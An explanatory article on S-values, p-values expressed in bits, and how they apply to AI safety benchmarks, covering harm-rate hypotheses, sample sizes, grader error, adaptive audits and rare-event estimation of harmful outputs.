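# Safety evaluation results in bits: what S-values measure and whether they can be added

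## P-values and the S-value scale

A safety benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI model produces harmful outputs. It consists of a set of prompts, such as requests for help with building a weapon, and a grader, which labels each output as harmful or not. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. The result is a count, such as 5 harmful outputs from 200 prompts.

Suppose a developer runs several of these benchmarks on one model before releasing it. The tests differ in length and subject, and the developer wants one number for how much evidence the counts provide against a claim such as "this model is safe to deploy". The S-value is a plausible candidate because it expresses the result of a statistical test in bits, the unit of information in computer science, and the developer might hope to add up the bits from several tests. Whether that works depends on what the bits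 measure. S-values get most of their meaning from p-values, so this section explains p-values first.

### P-values and the test model

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the hypothesis under test and all the background assumptions are true. For the 5 harmful outputs from 200 prompts, the hypothesis might be that the model's harm rate (the probability that a prompt of this kind draws a harmful output) is at most 1%. At a harm rate of exactly 1%, the expected count is 2. The p-value is the chance of 5 or more, which is 0.052 under the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count in a fixed number of independent trials. The calculation uses 1% because, of the harm rates the hypothesis allows, it makes 5 or more harmful outputs most likely.

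The calculation assumes a harm rate of 1% and gives a probability for the count, so 0.052 does not mean there is a 5.2% chance that the harm rate is at most 1%. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, call this kind of misreading an inversion fallacy because it swaps the roles of the observations and the hypothesis.

The background assumptions matter as much as the hypothesis. In *Statistical methods*, the epidemiologist and statistician Sander Greenland (2025) writes the two together as M = (H, A), where H is the target hypothesis and A is the set of auxiliary assumptions used in the calculation. M is the test model (a statistical model, not the AI model on the benchmark). In the example, A includes the assumptions that the prompts are a random sample of the relevant kind, that the outputs are independent, and that the grader makes no mistakes.

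A small p-value is evidence against the combination of H and A. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs. A model with a true harm rate of 1% will then be flagged on about 3% of prompts, and the chance of 5 or more flags in 200 rises from 0.052 to 0.71. Someone who knew only the p-value of 0.052 could not tell whether the AI model or the grader was at fault.

### From p-values to bits

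The S-value is the negative base-2 logarithm of the p-value:

s = −log2(p)

Halving the p-value adds one bit. A p-value of 1/32 gives 5 bits, and the 0.052 from the benchmark gives 4.3.

Rafi and Greenland explain the scale with a gambler who, before betting on tails, tosses a coin s times to check that it isn't loaded towards heads. If the coin is fair, the chance that every toss comes up heads is (1/2)^s. A result with an S-value of s bits is therefore as surprising under the test model as s heads in a row from a fair coin.

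| P-value | S-value (bits) | Closest run of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 10 |

The coin-toss comparison only works for a run of all heads. Huber (2025), in *Interpreting statistical evidence with S values*, likens 10.3 bits to ten tosses that give "either 10 heads or 10 tails", but the chance of one or the other is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1/512, which is 9 bits. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, point out that the comparison treats a coin loaded towards heads as the only alternative to a fair one, even when the original p-value came from a two-sided test.

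One reason to use the logarithm is that distances between p-values are misleading. The step from 0.9999 to 0.90 is exactly as long as the step from 0.10 to 0.0001. In bits, the first step goes from almost 0 to 0.15, while the second goes from 3.3 to 13.3, an increase equivalent to ten more heads in a row from a fair coin.

Taking the logarithm of a p-value adds no information and doesn't correct a bad p-value. Greenland's handbook chapter uses an invented survey of 600 people to test whether cannabis use and psychiatric diagnosis are unassociated. A standard large-sample approximation gives p = 0.016 (6.0 bits), while an exact calculation from the same table of counts gives p = 0.041 (4.6 bits). Rafi and Greenland warn against calling an S-value the information that "the data" supply against a hypothesis, because the value also depends on the test and its assumptions.

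### What happens when the test model is true

An S-value above zero is no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose that every part of the test model holds. A p-value is valid, in the strict sense, if it is then uniformly distributed, meaning that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The chance of a p-value of 1/32 or less is 1/32, so the chance of 5 bits or more is also 1/32. In general the chance of s bits or more is (1/2)^s. The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve of these chances, which here is

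∫ 2^(−s) ds, from 0 to infinity = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

With natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms, the unit is the nat and the average is exactly 1. Greenland and Rafi call this average the expected "noise" in an S-value. It is one reason they withdrew an earlier description of S-values as additive across independent sources.

A test of a true hypothesis yields 1.44 bits against it on average, so a single result of 1 or 2 bits is very weak evidence that the hypothesis is false. Five bits is stronger evidence, but a developer who runs 32 tests of true hypotheses should expect about one to reach five bits by chance.

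Benchmark results are counts, so their p-values can take only certain values and can't be uniformly distributed. With 200 prompts and a limit of 1%, for example, zero to six harmful outputs give S-values of 0, 0.2, 0.7, 1.6, 2.8, 4.3 and 6.0 bits, and no values in between are possible. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is still at most 0.05, and the same holds for every other cutoff. Statisticians call such p-values conservative. Greenland and Rafi treat the S-value from a conservative p-value as the minimum information that the test supplies against the test model.

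For a model whose harm rate is exactly 1%, the average S-value over repeated runs of the 200-prompt benchmark is about 1.07 bits, compared with 1.44 bits if the p-value were uniform. A model with a lower harm rate would average less. Greenland and Rafi note that exact p-values from discrete data get closer to uniform as the sample grows.

Conservative p-values err in a known direction. Other departures from validity are worse because they inflate the S-value. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study in which the researcher looks at the data up to 100 times and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. There was no real effect, yet 37.6% of the simulated studies stopped with a "significant" result, which means they reported at least 4.3 bits against a true hypothesis. The proportion should have been 5%. A developer who keeps adding prompts until the count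 looks interesting will have the same problem. The formula for the S-value is the same whatever the stopping rule, so the problem can't be detected from the S-value alone.

### Where the scale came from, and what it leaves out

The logarithm of a p-value is an old quantity, also known as surprisal, Shannon information or logworth. The current campaign for using it began with Greenland (2019), in *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should*. Responding to critics who said that p-values overstate the evidence against hypotheses, Greenland argued that people overstate it because they habitually treat p = 0.05 as just enough to reject something. Bits make it obvious how little evidence that is, since p = 0.05 equals 4.3 bits, hardly more than the 4 bits from four heads in a row. Rafi and Greenland (2020) made the same case at more length and recommended reporting S-values for several hypotheses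 side by side. Cole, Edwards and Greenland (2020), in *Surprise!*, argued that S-values help to communicate how limited the information from conventional statistics is.

The proposal aims to prevent misreading of P-values, mainly in medical research, where it is still fairly new. Huber applied it to pooled trials of a method for managing blood flow during surgery, and found 25.5 bits against "no effect" for infections of the surgical site but only 0.03 bits for repeat operations. Huber adds that no one has yet broadly assessed the scale's clinical usefulness.

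Greenland's main example in 2019 was a safety study that compared kidney problems in infants who took ibuprofen with those in infants who took only paracetamol. The estimated rate was 84% higher with ibuprofen, with a p-value of 0.25 for the hypothesis of no difference. According to the study's abstract, the rates "were not different". The study supplied 2 bits of information against no difference and 0.19 bits against a doubling of the rate with ibuprofen. It supplied less than 4.3 bits against any change in the rate from a one-third decrease to a fivefold increase. The study therefore provided almost no information about how the rates differed, but its abstract sounded reassuring. Greenland comments that a large p-value is not a "safety signal".

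If a benchmark produces no harmful outputs, the p-value for "the harm rate is at most 1%" is 1, because a count of zero or more is certain. The S-value is therefore 0 bits, whether the benchmark has 2 prompts or 2 million. A low S-value therefore doesn't measure evidence of safety, since 2 million prompts with no harmful outputs are much stronger evidence than 2.

S-values measure information against a hypothesis, given the assumptions, and never support for it. The scale's defenders have been consistent about this. Mansournia, Nazemipour and Etminan (2022), in *P-value, compatibility, and S-value*, observe that even a p-value of 1, which means no information against the model, doesn't show that the model is correct. Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, accepts that a large p-value can indicate consistency between data and hypothesis, but denies that it can by itself be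 evidence for the hypothesis. The reason, according to the 2025 handbook chapter, is that any dataset is also highly compatible with an endless number of other models. A benchmark run with no recorded harmful responses fits a harm rate of 1%, but it also fits a higher rate combined with luck, or a grader that misses harmful responses.

The most recent defences of S-values are more cautious than the early ones about how many bits should cause concern. Rovetta (2025), in *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference*, describes a drug developer whose data supply more than 4 bits against the hypothesis that the drug raises the risk of a severe side effect by 20%. Whether that is enough to go ahead depends on the harm from a false sense of safety, the loss from stopping a good drug, and how far the developer trusts the assumptions. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility,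 Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, goes further and retracts some earlier wording, so that the bits now count against a hypothesis's acceptability for some practical purpose, not its truth. The arithmetic is unchanged, but this interpretation rules out a universal pass mark in bits for release decisions.

### Two other quantities with similar names

"Surprisal" has another sense in language modeling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives this definition and relates the average surprisal over a body of text to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

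Token surprisal and S-values use the same formula but apply it to different probabilities. Token surprisal uses the probability that a language model assigns to one exact outcome, while an S-value uses the probability, under a statistician's test model, of the observed result or anything more extreme. For example, at a harm rate of 1%, the chance of exactly 5 harmful outputs in 200 is 0.036, which has a surprisal of 4.8 bits. The S-value is 4.3 bits because it also counts results with more than 5 harmful outputs. Low token surprisal does not show that an output is safe, since a harmful output can consist entirely of tokens to which the model assigned high probability.

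The name "S-value" can also cause confusion because Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, originally used it for a different statistic, with the S standing for "safe". Their statistic is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis holds, so large values count against the hypothesis. It is now called the e-value. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, recall that five researchers who had been working on the idea under different names agreed on the new term in 2020. The June 2020 revision of *Safe Testing* uses the new term almost throughout.

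Greenland and Rafi point out that their S-value, in nats, also meets the definition of the other S-value, because its average is at most 1 when the test model is true and the p-value is valid or conservative. In bits, the average can be as high as 1.44, so their S-value no longer meets that definition.

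## Turning "safe to deploy" into a hypothesis that can be tested

From the claim "the harm rate is at most 1%", a statistician can calculate the chance of 5 or more harmful outputs in 200 prompts. "This model is safe to deploy" doesn't assign a probability to any result, because it leaves open what counts as harmful, where the prompts come from, who judges the outputs and how many harmful ones a safe model may produce. Without that probability, there is no p-value to convert into bits.

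### What the hypothesis has to specify

Developers often summarise adversarial tests with an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that drew a harmful response. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this fraction estimates a definite quantity only once the testers have stated a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. They distinguish the criterion from the grader, which only approximates it. A criterion can also be precise but bad, such as their example of a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

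Test conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed, can change a model's attack success rate a great deal. If a single attempt at some request succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts at the same request will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%.

It also matters whether the rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2% of prompts. Users would care more about the rate per response, since responses are what they receive. But readers can't work out that rate, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

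The hypothesis also needs a limit, θ, on the rate of harmful outputs. Statistical theory does not determine what that limit should be. A limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 harmful outputs per million prompts of the relevant kind, which might be tolerable for mild insults but not for instructions on making a nerve agent.

These choices define two opposing hypotheses about the harm rate. The safety hypothesis is that the rate is at or below θ, and the danger hypothesis is that it is at or above θ. (The overlap at exactly θ makes no practical difference.) Both concern one kind of harm and one source of prompts. It is a separate assumption that those prompts resemble the ones the model will receive after release.

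### What a harm rate leaves out of the decision

Even a perfectly known harm rate wouldn't settle whether to deploy. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, points out that developers evaluate a model but deploy a system, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. For losses that arise through a technical failure, Srivastava writes the expected loss as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

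A count of harmful outputs is mainly evidence about the first factor. Suppose one customer-service model approves an oversized refund in 1% of requests, and a check on the company's server blocks all but one in a thousand of these. If an oversized refund costs $500, the expected loss is half a cent per request. A second model makes the mistake in only 0.1% of requests but has no check behind it, so its expected loss is 50 cents per request, a hundred times as much. Srivastava's wider framework is an untested proposal, but this formula is just the chain rule of probability.

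A p-value also leaves out the benefits of deployment and the downsides of delay. In Kaur's decision rule, a developer who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Those odds depend partly on what the developer believed before the test, which the p-value doesn't include either. A developer can therefore collect bits against a claim about the harm rate and use them in deciding whether to deploy, but can't collect bits for or against "safe to deploy" itself.

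### Testing the safety hypothesis

Suppose the limit is 0.1% and a model gives 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 independent prompts. At a harm rate of exactly 0.1%, the expected count is 1. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 harmful outputs are 0.368, 0.368, 0.184 and 0.061, which add up to 0.981. The chance of 4 or more is the remainder, 0.019, and

S = −log2(0.019) ≈ 5.7 bits.

This result is nearly as surprising as six heads in a row from a fair coin. It is evidence against the safety hypothesis and the assumptions about the prompts and grader, taken together. Three harmful outputs would have given 3.6 bits, two would have given 1.9, and one would have given 0.7.

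A run with no harmful outputs always gives 0 bits in this test. A developer can therefore get a reassuring number by keeping the test short. On 20 prompts, a model whose true harm rate is 1%, ten times the limit, has an 82% chance of finishing with 0 bits.

### Testing the danger hypothesis

The remedy is to start from the claim that the model is unsafe, called the null hypothesis, and try to reject it. In *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above a chosen limit, and rejecting it certifies the model. Wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis means certifying an unsafe model, and the significance level caps the probability of this error. The opposite error is to withhold a certificate from an acceptable model.

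For a clean result, an evaluation in which the grader found no harmful output, the p-value takes one line to derive. If the harm rate is r, each prompt has a probability 1 − r of passing without a harmful output, and n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − r)^n. The danger hypothesis allows any r from θ upwards, and this probability is largest at r = θ. Low counts are now the extreme ones, and no count is lower than zero, so there is nothing further to add:

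p = (1 − θ)^n

S = −n·log2(1 − θ)

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the p-value against a harm rate of 1% or more is 0.99^520 = 0.0054, or 7.5 bits. Against a rate of 0.1% or more, it is 0.999^520 = 0.59, or 0.75 bits, which is less than the 1 bit from a fair coin landing heads once. The same run is fairly strong evidence against the first hypothesis but almost none against the second, so a report of "7.5 bits" means little unless it states which harm rate was tested.

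Each clean prompt contributes −log2(1 − θ) bits, which is 0.0145 when the limit θ is 1% and about a tenth of that when it is 0.1%. The table shows how quickly this contribution shrinks as the harm becomes rarer.

| Clean prompts | Bits against a rate of 1% or more | 0.1% or more | 0.01% or more | 0.001% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2,100 | 30.4 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
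| 10,000 | 145 | 14.4 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 1,450 | 144 | 14.4 | 1.4 |

The largest entries shouldn't be taken literally. A result of 145 bits corresponds to a p-value of about 10^−44, and the chance that someone misconfigured the grader is far higher. At that point, further clean prompts add almost no evidence about the harm rate, because a faulty assumption is a much better explanation for any surprising result.

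A low number of bits against the danger hypothesis doesn't show that a model is dangerous, either. Twenty clean prompts give only 0.03 bits against a failure rate of 0.1% or more, however safe the model is.

### The rule of three

When θ is small, (1 − θ)^n is close to e^(−nθ), and the formula simplifies to

S ≈ 1.44 × nθ.

Here nθ is the expected number of harmful outputs from a model exactly at the limit. When nθ is about 3, the p-value falls to 0.05, which is an S-value of 4.3 bits. This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If n trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. For 520 prompts with no harmful outputs, the rule gives a bound of 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or roughly one in 174.

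The rule also gives the number of prompts a developer needs. Getting a p-value below 0.05 takes about 300 clean prompts (299 exactly) against a rate of 1% or more, and about 3,000 (2,995 exactly) against a rate of 0.1% or more. Of the eight widely used test suites Kaur compared with these figures, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100. Kaur concludes that such benchmarks are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The arithmetic supports this as long as the prompts are independent.

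A model with a harm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 prompts without a harmful output, so a developer shouldn't count on a clean result. A model can still pass with a harmful output, because the test works for any count. The p-value is the chance of that count or a lower one at a rate of θ. But with one harmful output, it takes about 4,740 prompts to reach p = 0.05 against a rate of 0.1% or more.

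The 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts gave 5.7 bits against a rate of 0.1% or less. At a rate of 1%, 10 harmful outputs would be expected, and the chance of 4 or fewer is 0.029, which gives 5.1 bits against a rate of 1% or more. The result is similarly strong evidence against both hypotheses, and fits best with rates in between. If the agreed limit was 0.1%, a developer who published only the second figure would be reporting accurately but leaving out the evidence that the model exceeds the limit.

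An imperfect grader changes the limit that the test is really about. Feng and colleagues show that if the grader flags a fraction TPR of harmful outputs and a fraction FPR of harmless ones, then a true harm rate of θ produces flags at a rate of

θ′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

Suppose a grader never flags a harmless output but misses one harmful output in five. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the grader then flags only 0.8%, and 520 prompts without a flag give 6.0 bits instead of 7.5. In practice, nobody knows the grader's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate them from a small set of human-labeled outputs and make the test stricter to allow for error in the estimates. They find that this uncertainty makes the test considerably less powerful than an ideal test with known error rates.

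### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's

The tests so far concern the average harm rate over a source of prompts, which can be low even when one group of prompts has a high rate. Suppose a model gives harmful outputs to 15% of prompts in one language and to none in any other. If that language makes up 5% of the prompts, the overall harm rate is 0.75%. The model meets a limit of 1% but is still unsafe for anyone who writes in that language. A random sample of 520 prompts would contain only about 26 in that language. If all 520 outputs were harmless, the sample would give 7.5 bits against an overall harm rate of 1% or more, but only 0.38 bits against a rate of 1% or more within that language.

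Auditors who suspect a weakness of this kind follow up whatever looks promising instead of sampling at random, and they stop when they think they have enough evidence. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use a pair of hypotheses to work out what can be concluded from such a search.

The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. A failure mode here is a subgroup that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs (5% in the paper's experiments) and has an average score below a target. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the auditor has found convincing evidence of a failure mode. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find one. This means that from some point within a budget of m observations onward, the strategy selects only subgroups that fall below the target. Rejecting this second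 hypothesis means that the model has passed the audit.

These two hypotheses can both be false, unlike the safety and danger hypotheses they resemble. If a failure mode exists but the auditor's strategy never settles on it, both the model's hypothesis and the auditor's are false. The model then passes without a statistical error, because the tests rejected a hypothesis about the strategy.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the auditor's hypothesis is true exactly when the model's is false, so passing the audit does certify that there is no failure mode. First, the strategy must be asymptotically consistent, which means that whenever a failing subgroup exists, the subgroups the auditor picks eventually perform below the target too. Second, the budget m must grow without limit. Some simple strategies are consistent, such as sampling at random while fitting a statistical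 model that predicts where scores will be low. But consistency only describes long-run behavior, so a consistent auditor with 50 test cases may still be far from finding a failing subgroup.

They also prove that an auditor can't declare a pass early. Before the m-th observation, no test that stays valid under arbitrary stopping can reject the auditor's hypothesis more often when it is false than when it is true. Their own tests, which use a sequential relative of the e-value, therefore start counting evidence for a pass only once the budget is used up.

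The experiments show how much a system's chance of passing depends on the auditor. One used difficult science questions and simulated AI systems that did worse on chemistry. Auditors who had fixed their sampling plan in advance had little power to find the weakness and often passed the flawed systems. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 observations. In another experiment, a language model extracted social information from clinical notes, with a target accuracy of 83%. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

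Passing a weak audit shows that one search found no failure, but it says very little about whether there was one to find. A benchmark with a fixed list of prompts is close to the weakest kind of audit, because its results don't affect which prompts are tried next. The bits from a clean run are evidence against a high average failure rate over the source of its prompts, and a developer shouldn't present them as evidence that no failure mode exists.

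### Rates too low for clean results

By the rule of three, getting a p-value below 0.05 takes about 3 million prompts with no harmful outputs if the limit on the harmful-output rate is one in a million, and about 3 billion if it is one in a billion. Rates this low still matter when a model answers billions of queries a day, so several groups have tried to estimate them without waiting for harmful outputs to occur by chance.

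An early attempt, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used extrapolation. It estimated the probability that each query in a test set would elicit a given behaviour, then used the ten highest values to predict the worst cases in a much larger set. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from only 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse tests. To save compute, the paper mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword instead of sampling full responses.

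Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful response directly. To show why one response per prompt is not enough, they first gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response.

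Sampling 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of compute, so the paper uses importance sampling. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by partly removing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, then sample from that version, where harmful responses are common. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If those probabilities are 1/100,000 and 1/10, the response's weight is 1/10,000. The average of these weights is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful responses. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 10^−4 from 500 responses. It requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the grader carry over into the estimate.

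These are rates for a single prompt, and they vary enormously with the wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. An ordinary paraphrase raised it to 19%. This limits how well the method can estimate the harm rate over a whole source of prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand has a 19% chance of drawing a harmful response and the rest have a chance of one in a million. The overall rate is then about 0.02%, nearly all of it from the rare prompts. A sample of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of including none of them. Better sampling of responses doesn't fix this, because the number of prompts sampled also limits what a clean result can show.

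*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests estimation methods at lower rates, between 10^−5 and 10^−9, on small transformers with one to four layers. It reports that methods which search for triggering inputs often find none and return an estimate of exactly zero. The best of the other methods depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. When it penalised them much more than overestimates, a method that tended to guess too high could beat a less biased one. That may be the right way to score estimates of a rare catastrophe, since an underestimate can lead to the release of an unsafe model.

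*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's weights to make the rare event more likely, then applies the same kind of correction as Angell and colleagues. The method was tested on 319 events in two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In most of these events, a particular token appeared in the output. Token events were chosen because their true rate can be calculated accurately from the model's token probabilities, even at 10^−9. Plain sampling would need about 10^11 outputs to estimate a rate that low with a standard error of 10%. For token events rarer than 10^−7, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. But a token is a much simpler target than a harmful response, which a model can phrase in many ways. If training amplifies only some of those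 ways, the estimate will usually be too low, and the diagnostics can miss the problem because the missing cases never appear in the sample.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest alternative, which samples from the original model instead of a modified one. The method pauses at intervals, copies partial responses that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. On Llama-3.1-8B, in three categories of harmful request, its average estimates were 14% to 26% away from a brute-force reference, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. The harmful responses in that test were not very rare, with reference rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. On a small story-writing model with a rate of about 1.2 × 10^−5, one version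 of the method came within 1% of the reference on average. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the reference rested on about 13 toxic stories among a million, which made it uncertain by more than a quarter, and the standard deviation between runs was larger than the rate being estimated.

None of these estimates converts directly into bits. The formula for clean results doesn't apply, because the samples aren't independent, equally weighted draws from the original model. An estimate of one in a million from 500 weighted samples is therefore not equivalent to a clean run of 3 million prompts. To get a valid S-value against "the rate is at least θ", a developer would need to know how often the method returns an estimate that low when the true rate is θ. Yang and colleagues could check this kind of error because they knew the true rates, but nobody knows the true rate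 of a real harm as rare as one in a billion.

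## How S-value bits compare with other measures of evidence

Two evaluation results with S-values of 5 bits each are equally surprising under their own test models, but they may differ in how strongly they count against a claim about the AI model. This difference matters when adding the bits together. Other statistical measures of evidence can also be written in bits, but they often give a different number for the same result.

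### Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed data are under one hypothesis than under another. The chance of a clean result on all 520 AdvBench prompts is 0.995^520, or 7.4%, if the harm rate is 0.5%, and 0.99^520, or 0.54%, if the rate is 1%. The ratio is 13.7, so the result favours 0.5% over 1% by log2(13.7), or 3.8 bits. The S-value of the same result against a rate of 1% or more was 7.5 bits.

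The two numbers differ because the likelihood ratio also depends on how surprising the result is under the rival hypothesis. A clean result has a surprisal of 7.54 bits if the rate is 1% and 3.76 bits if it is 0.5%, a difference of 3.78 bits.

If the rival hypothesis is a harm rate of zero, a clean result is certain. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.99^520, or 186, which is 7.5 bits, the same as the S-value. No likelihood ratio against 1% can be larger, because no rival can give the result a probability above 1. The S-value of a clean result therefore equals the evidence for a model that never produces a harmful output over a model exactly at the 1% limit, though few developers would claim a harm rate of zero.

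This equality holds only for clean results. Four harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts gave 5.7 bits against a rate of 0.1% or less. The best-fitting rate is 0.4%, which would produce exactly four harmful outputs only 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio for 0.4% over 0.1% is 12.8, or 3.7 bits. This is the highest likelihood ratio any rate can have against 0.1%, and it is 2 bits lower than the S-value.

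A likelihood ratio compares two single rates, but the safety and danger hypotheses each cover a range of rates. A Bayes factor averages the probability of the data over each range, weighting each rate by how plausible it was before the test (the prior distribution). If each hypothesis is a single rate, the Bayes factor equals the likelihood ratio, as *E-values* (2019) notes. The table applies all three measures to the 520 clean prompts.

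| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| S-value against a rate of 1% or more | 7.5 |
| Likelihood ratio, 0.5% over 1% | 3.8 |
| Likelihood ratio, 0.1% over 1% | 6.8 |
| Likelihood ratio, 0% over 1% | 7.5 |
| Bayes factor, rates spread evenly over 0–1% against exactly 1% | 5.2 |
| Bayes factor, 0–1% against 1–2%, each spread evenly | 7.6 |
| Bayes factor, 0–1% against 1–100%, each spread evenly | 14.2 |

The last figure is high because most rates between 1% and 100% make 520 clean prompts practically impossible, while the S-value uses only the 1% rate. A Bayes factor can therefore be well below or well above the S-value, depending on the prior, and reasonable people could choose different priors.

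Defenders of S-values don't claim that a single S-value compares hypotheses. Rovetta treats it as a description of how far the data lie from one test model's predictions, which requires no rival model. Rafi and Greenland's advice to report S-values for several hypotheses also answers much of the objection. For a clean result, subtracting the S-value against a rate of 0.5% or more from the S-value against a rate of 1% or more even gives the likelihood ratio in bits: 7.54 − 3.76 = 3.78, as before. A developer who publishes only the 7.54 leaves out the second S-value used in this comparison.

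### How far a p-value can shift the odds

Many published results give a p-value but no rival hypothesis. In *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) calculated the largest Bayes factor that a given p-value could correspond to. They first simulate a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have no effect. Among the trials with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23%, and typically close to 50%, involve a drug with no effect.

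The share of ineffective drugs is so high because a p-value near 0.05 isn't much more common for drugs that work than for drugs that don't. In the simulation, a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is at most 3.7 times as probable with an effective drug as with an ineffective one. Very effective drugs usually produce much smaller p-values. The S-value's 4.3 bits are based on the probability of any p-value from 0 to 0.05 when the drug is ineffective, so they group a borderline result with far more extreme ones. Among all results with a p-value below 0.05, the minimum share of ineffective drugs would be 4.8%, compared with 23% among those with a p-value near 0.05.

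Their general result is a lower bound on the Bayes factor for the tested hypothesis over its rival:

B ≥ −e·p·ln(p), for p below 1/e (about 0.37)

The result can therefore favour the rival by at most the reciprocal of the bound. In bits, this maximum is S − log2(1.88 × S), where S is the S-value.

| P-value | S-value (bits) | Largest Bayes factor against the hypothesis (bits) | As odds | Lowest probability of the hypothesis, starting from 50% |
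|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 to 1 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 53 to 1 | 1.8% |

The simplest derivation treats the p-value itself as the data. If the tested hypothesis holds, all p-values are equally likely, so their probability density is 1 everywhere. Under a rival hypothesis, small p-values should be more common. Sellke and colleagues describe this with the density ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ puts more p-values near zero. At p = 0.05, this density reaches its maximum of 2.46 when ξ is about 0.33. The p-value is therefore at most 2.46 times as probable under any rival of this form as under the tested hypothesis, and log2(2.46) is 1.3 bits.

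The bound also holds for a wider class of rivals, those for which −ln(p) has a decreasing failure rate. Roughly, this means that as you lower a cutoff, the p-values below it must remain at least as crowded towards zero as before. The p-value must also be valid in the strict sense, and the argument is mainly meant for precise hypotheses such as "the drug has no effect". Greenland and Rafi object that these are strong restrictions on the rivals. Without them, the best-fitting rival in a standard two-sided test at p = 0.05 has a likelihood ratio of 6.83, or 2.8 bits. That is more than twice the 1.3 bits in the table, but still well below the S-value.

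A clean benchmark run doesn't meet the conditions. Its p-value of 0.0054 is the lowest that 520 prompts can give against a rate of 1% or more, so p-values can't cluster any closer to zero. If a developer applied the formula anyway, it would put the maximum at 3.71 bits, but the likelihood ratio over a rate of 1% is 3.78 bits for a rate of 0.5% and 7.54 bits for a rate of zero.

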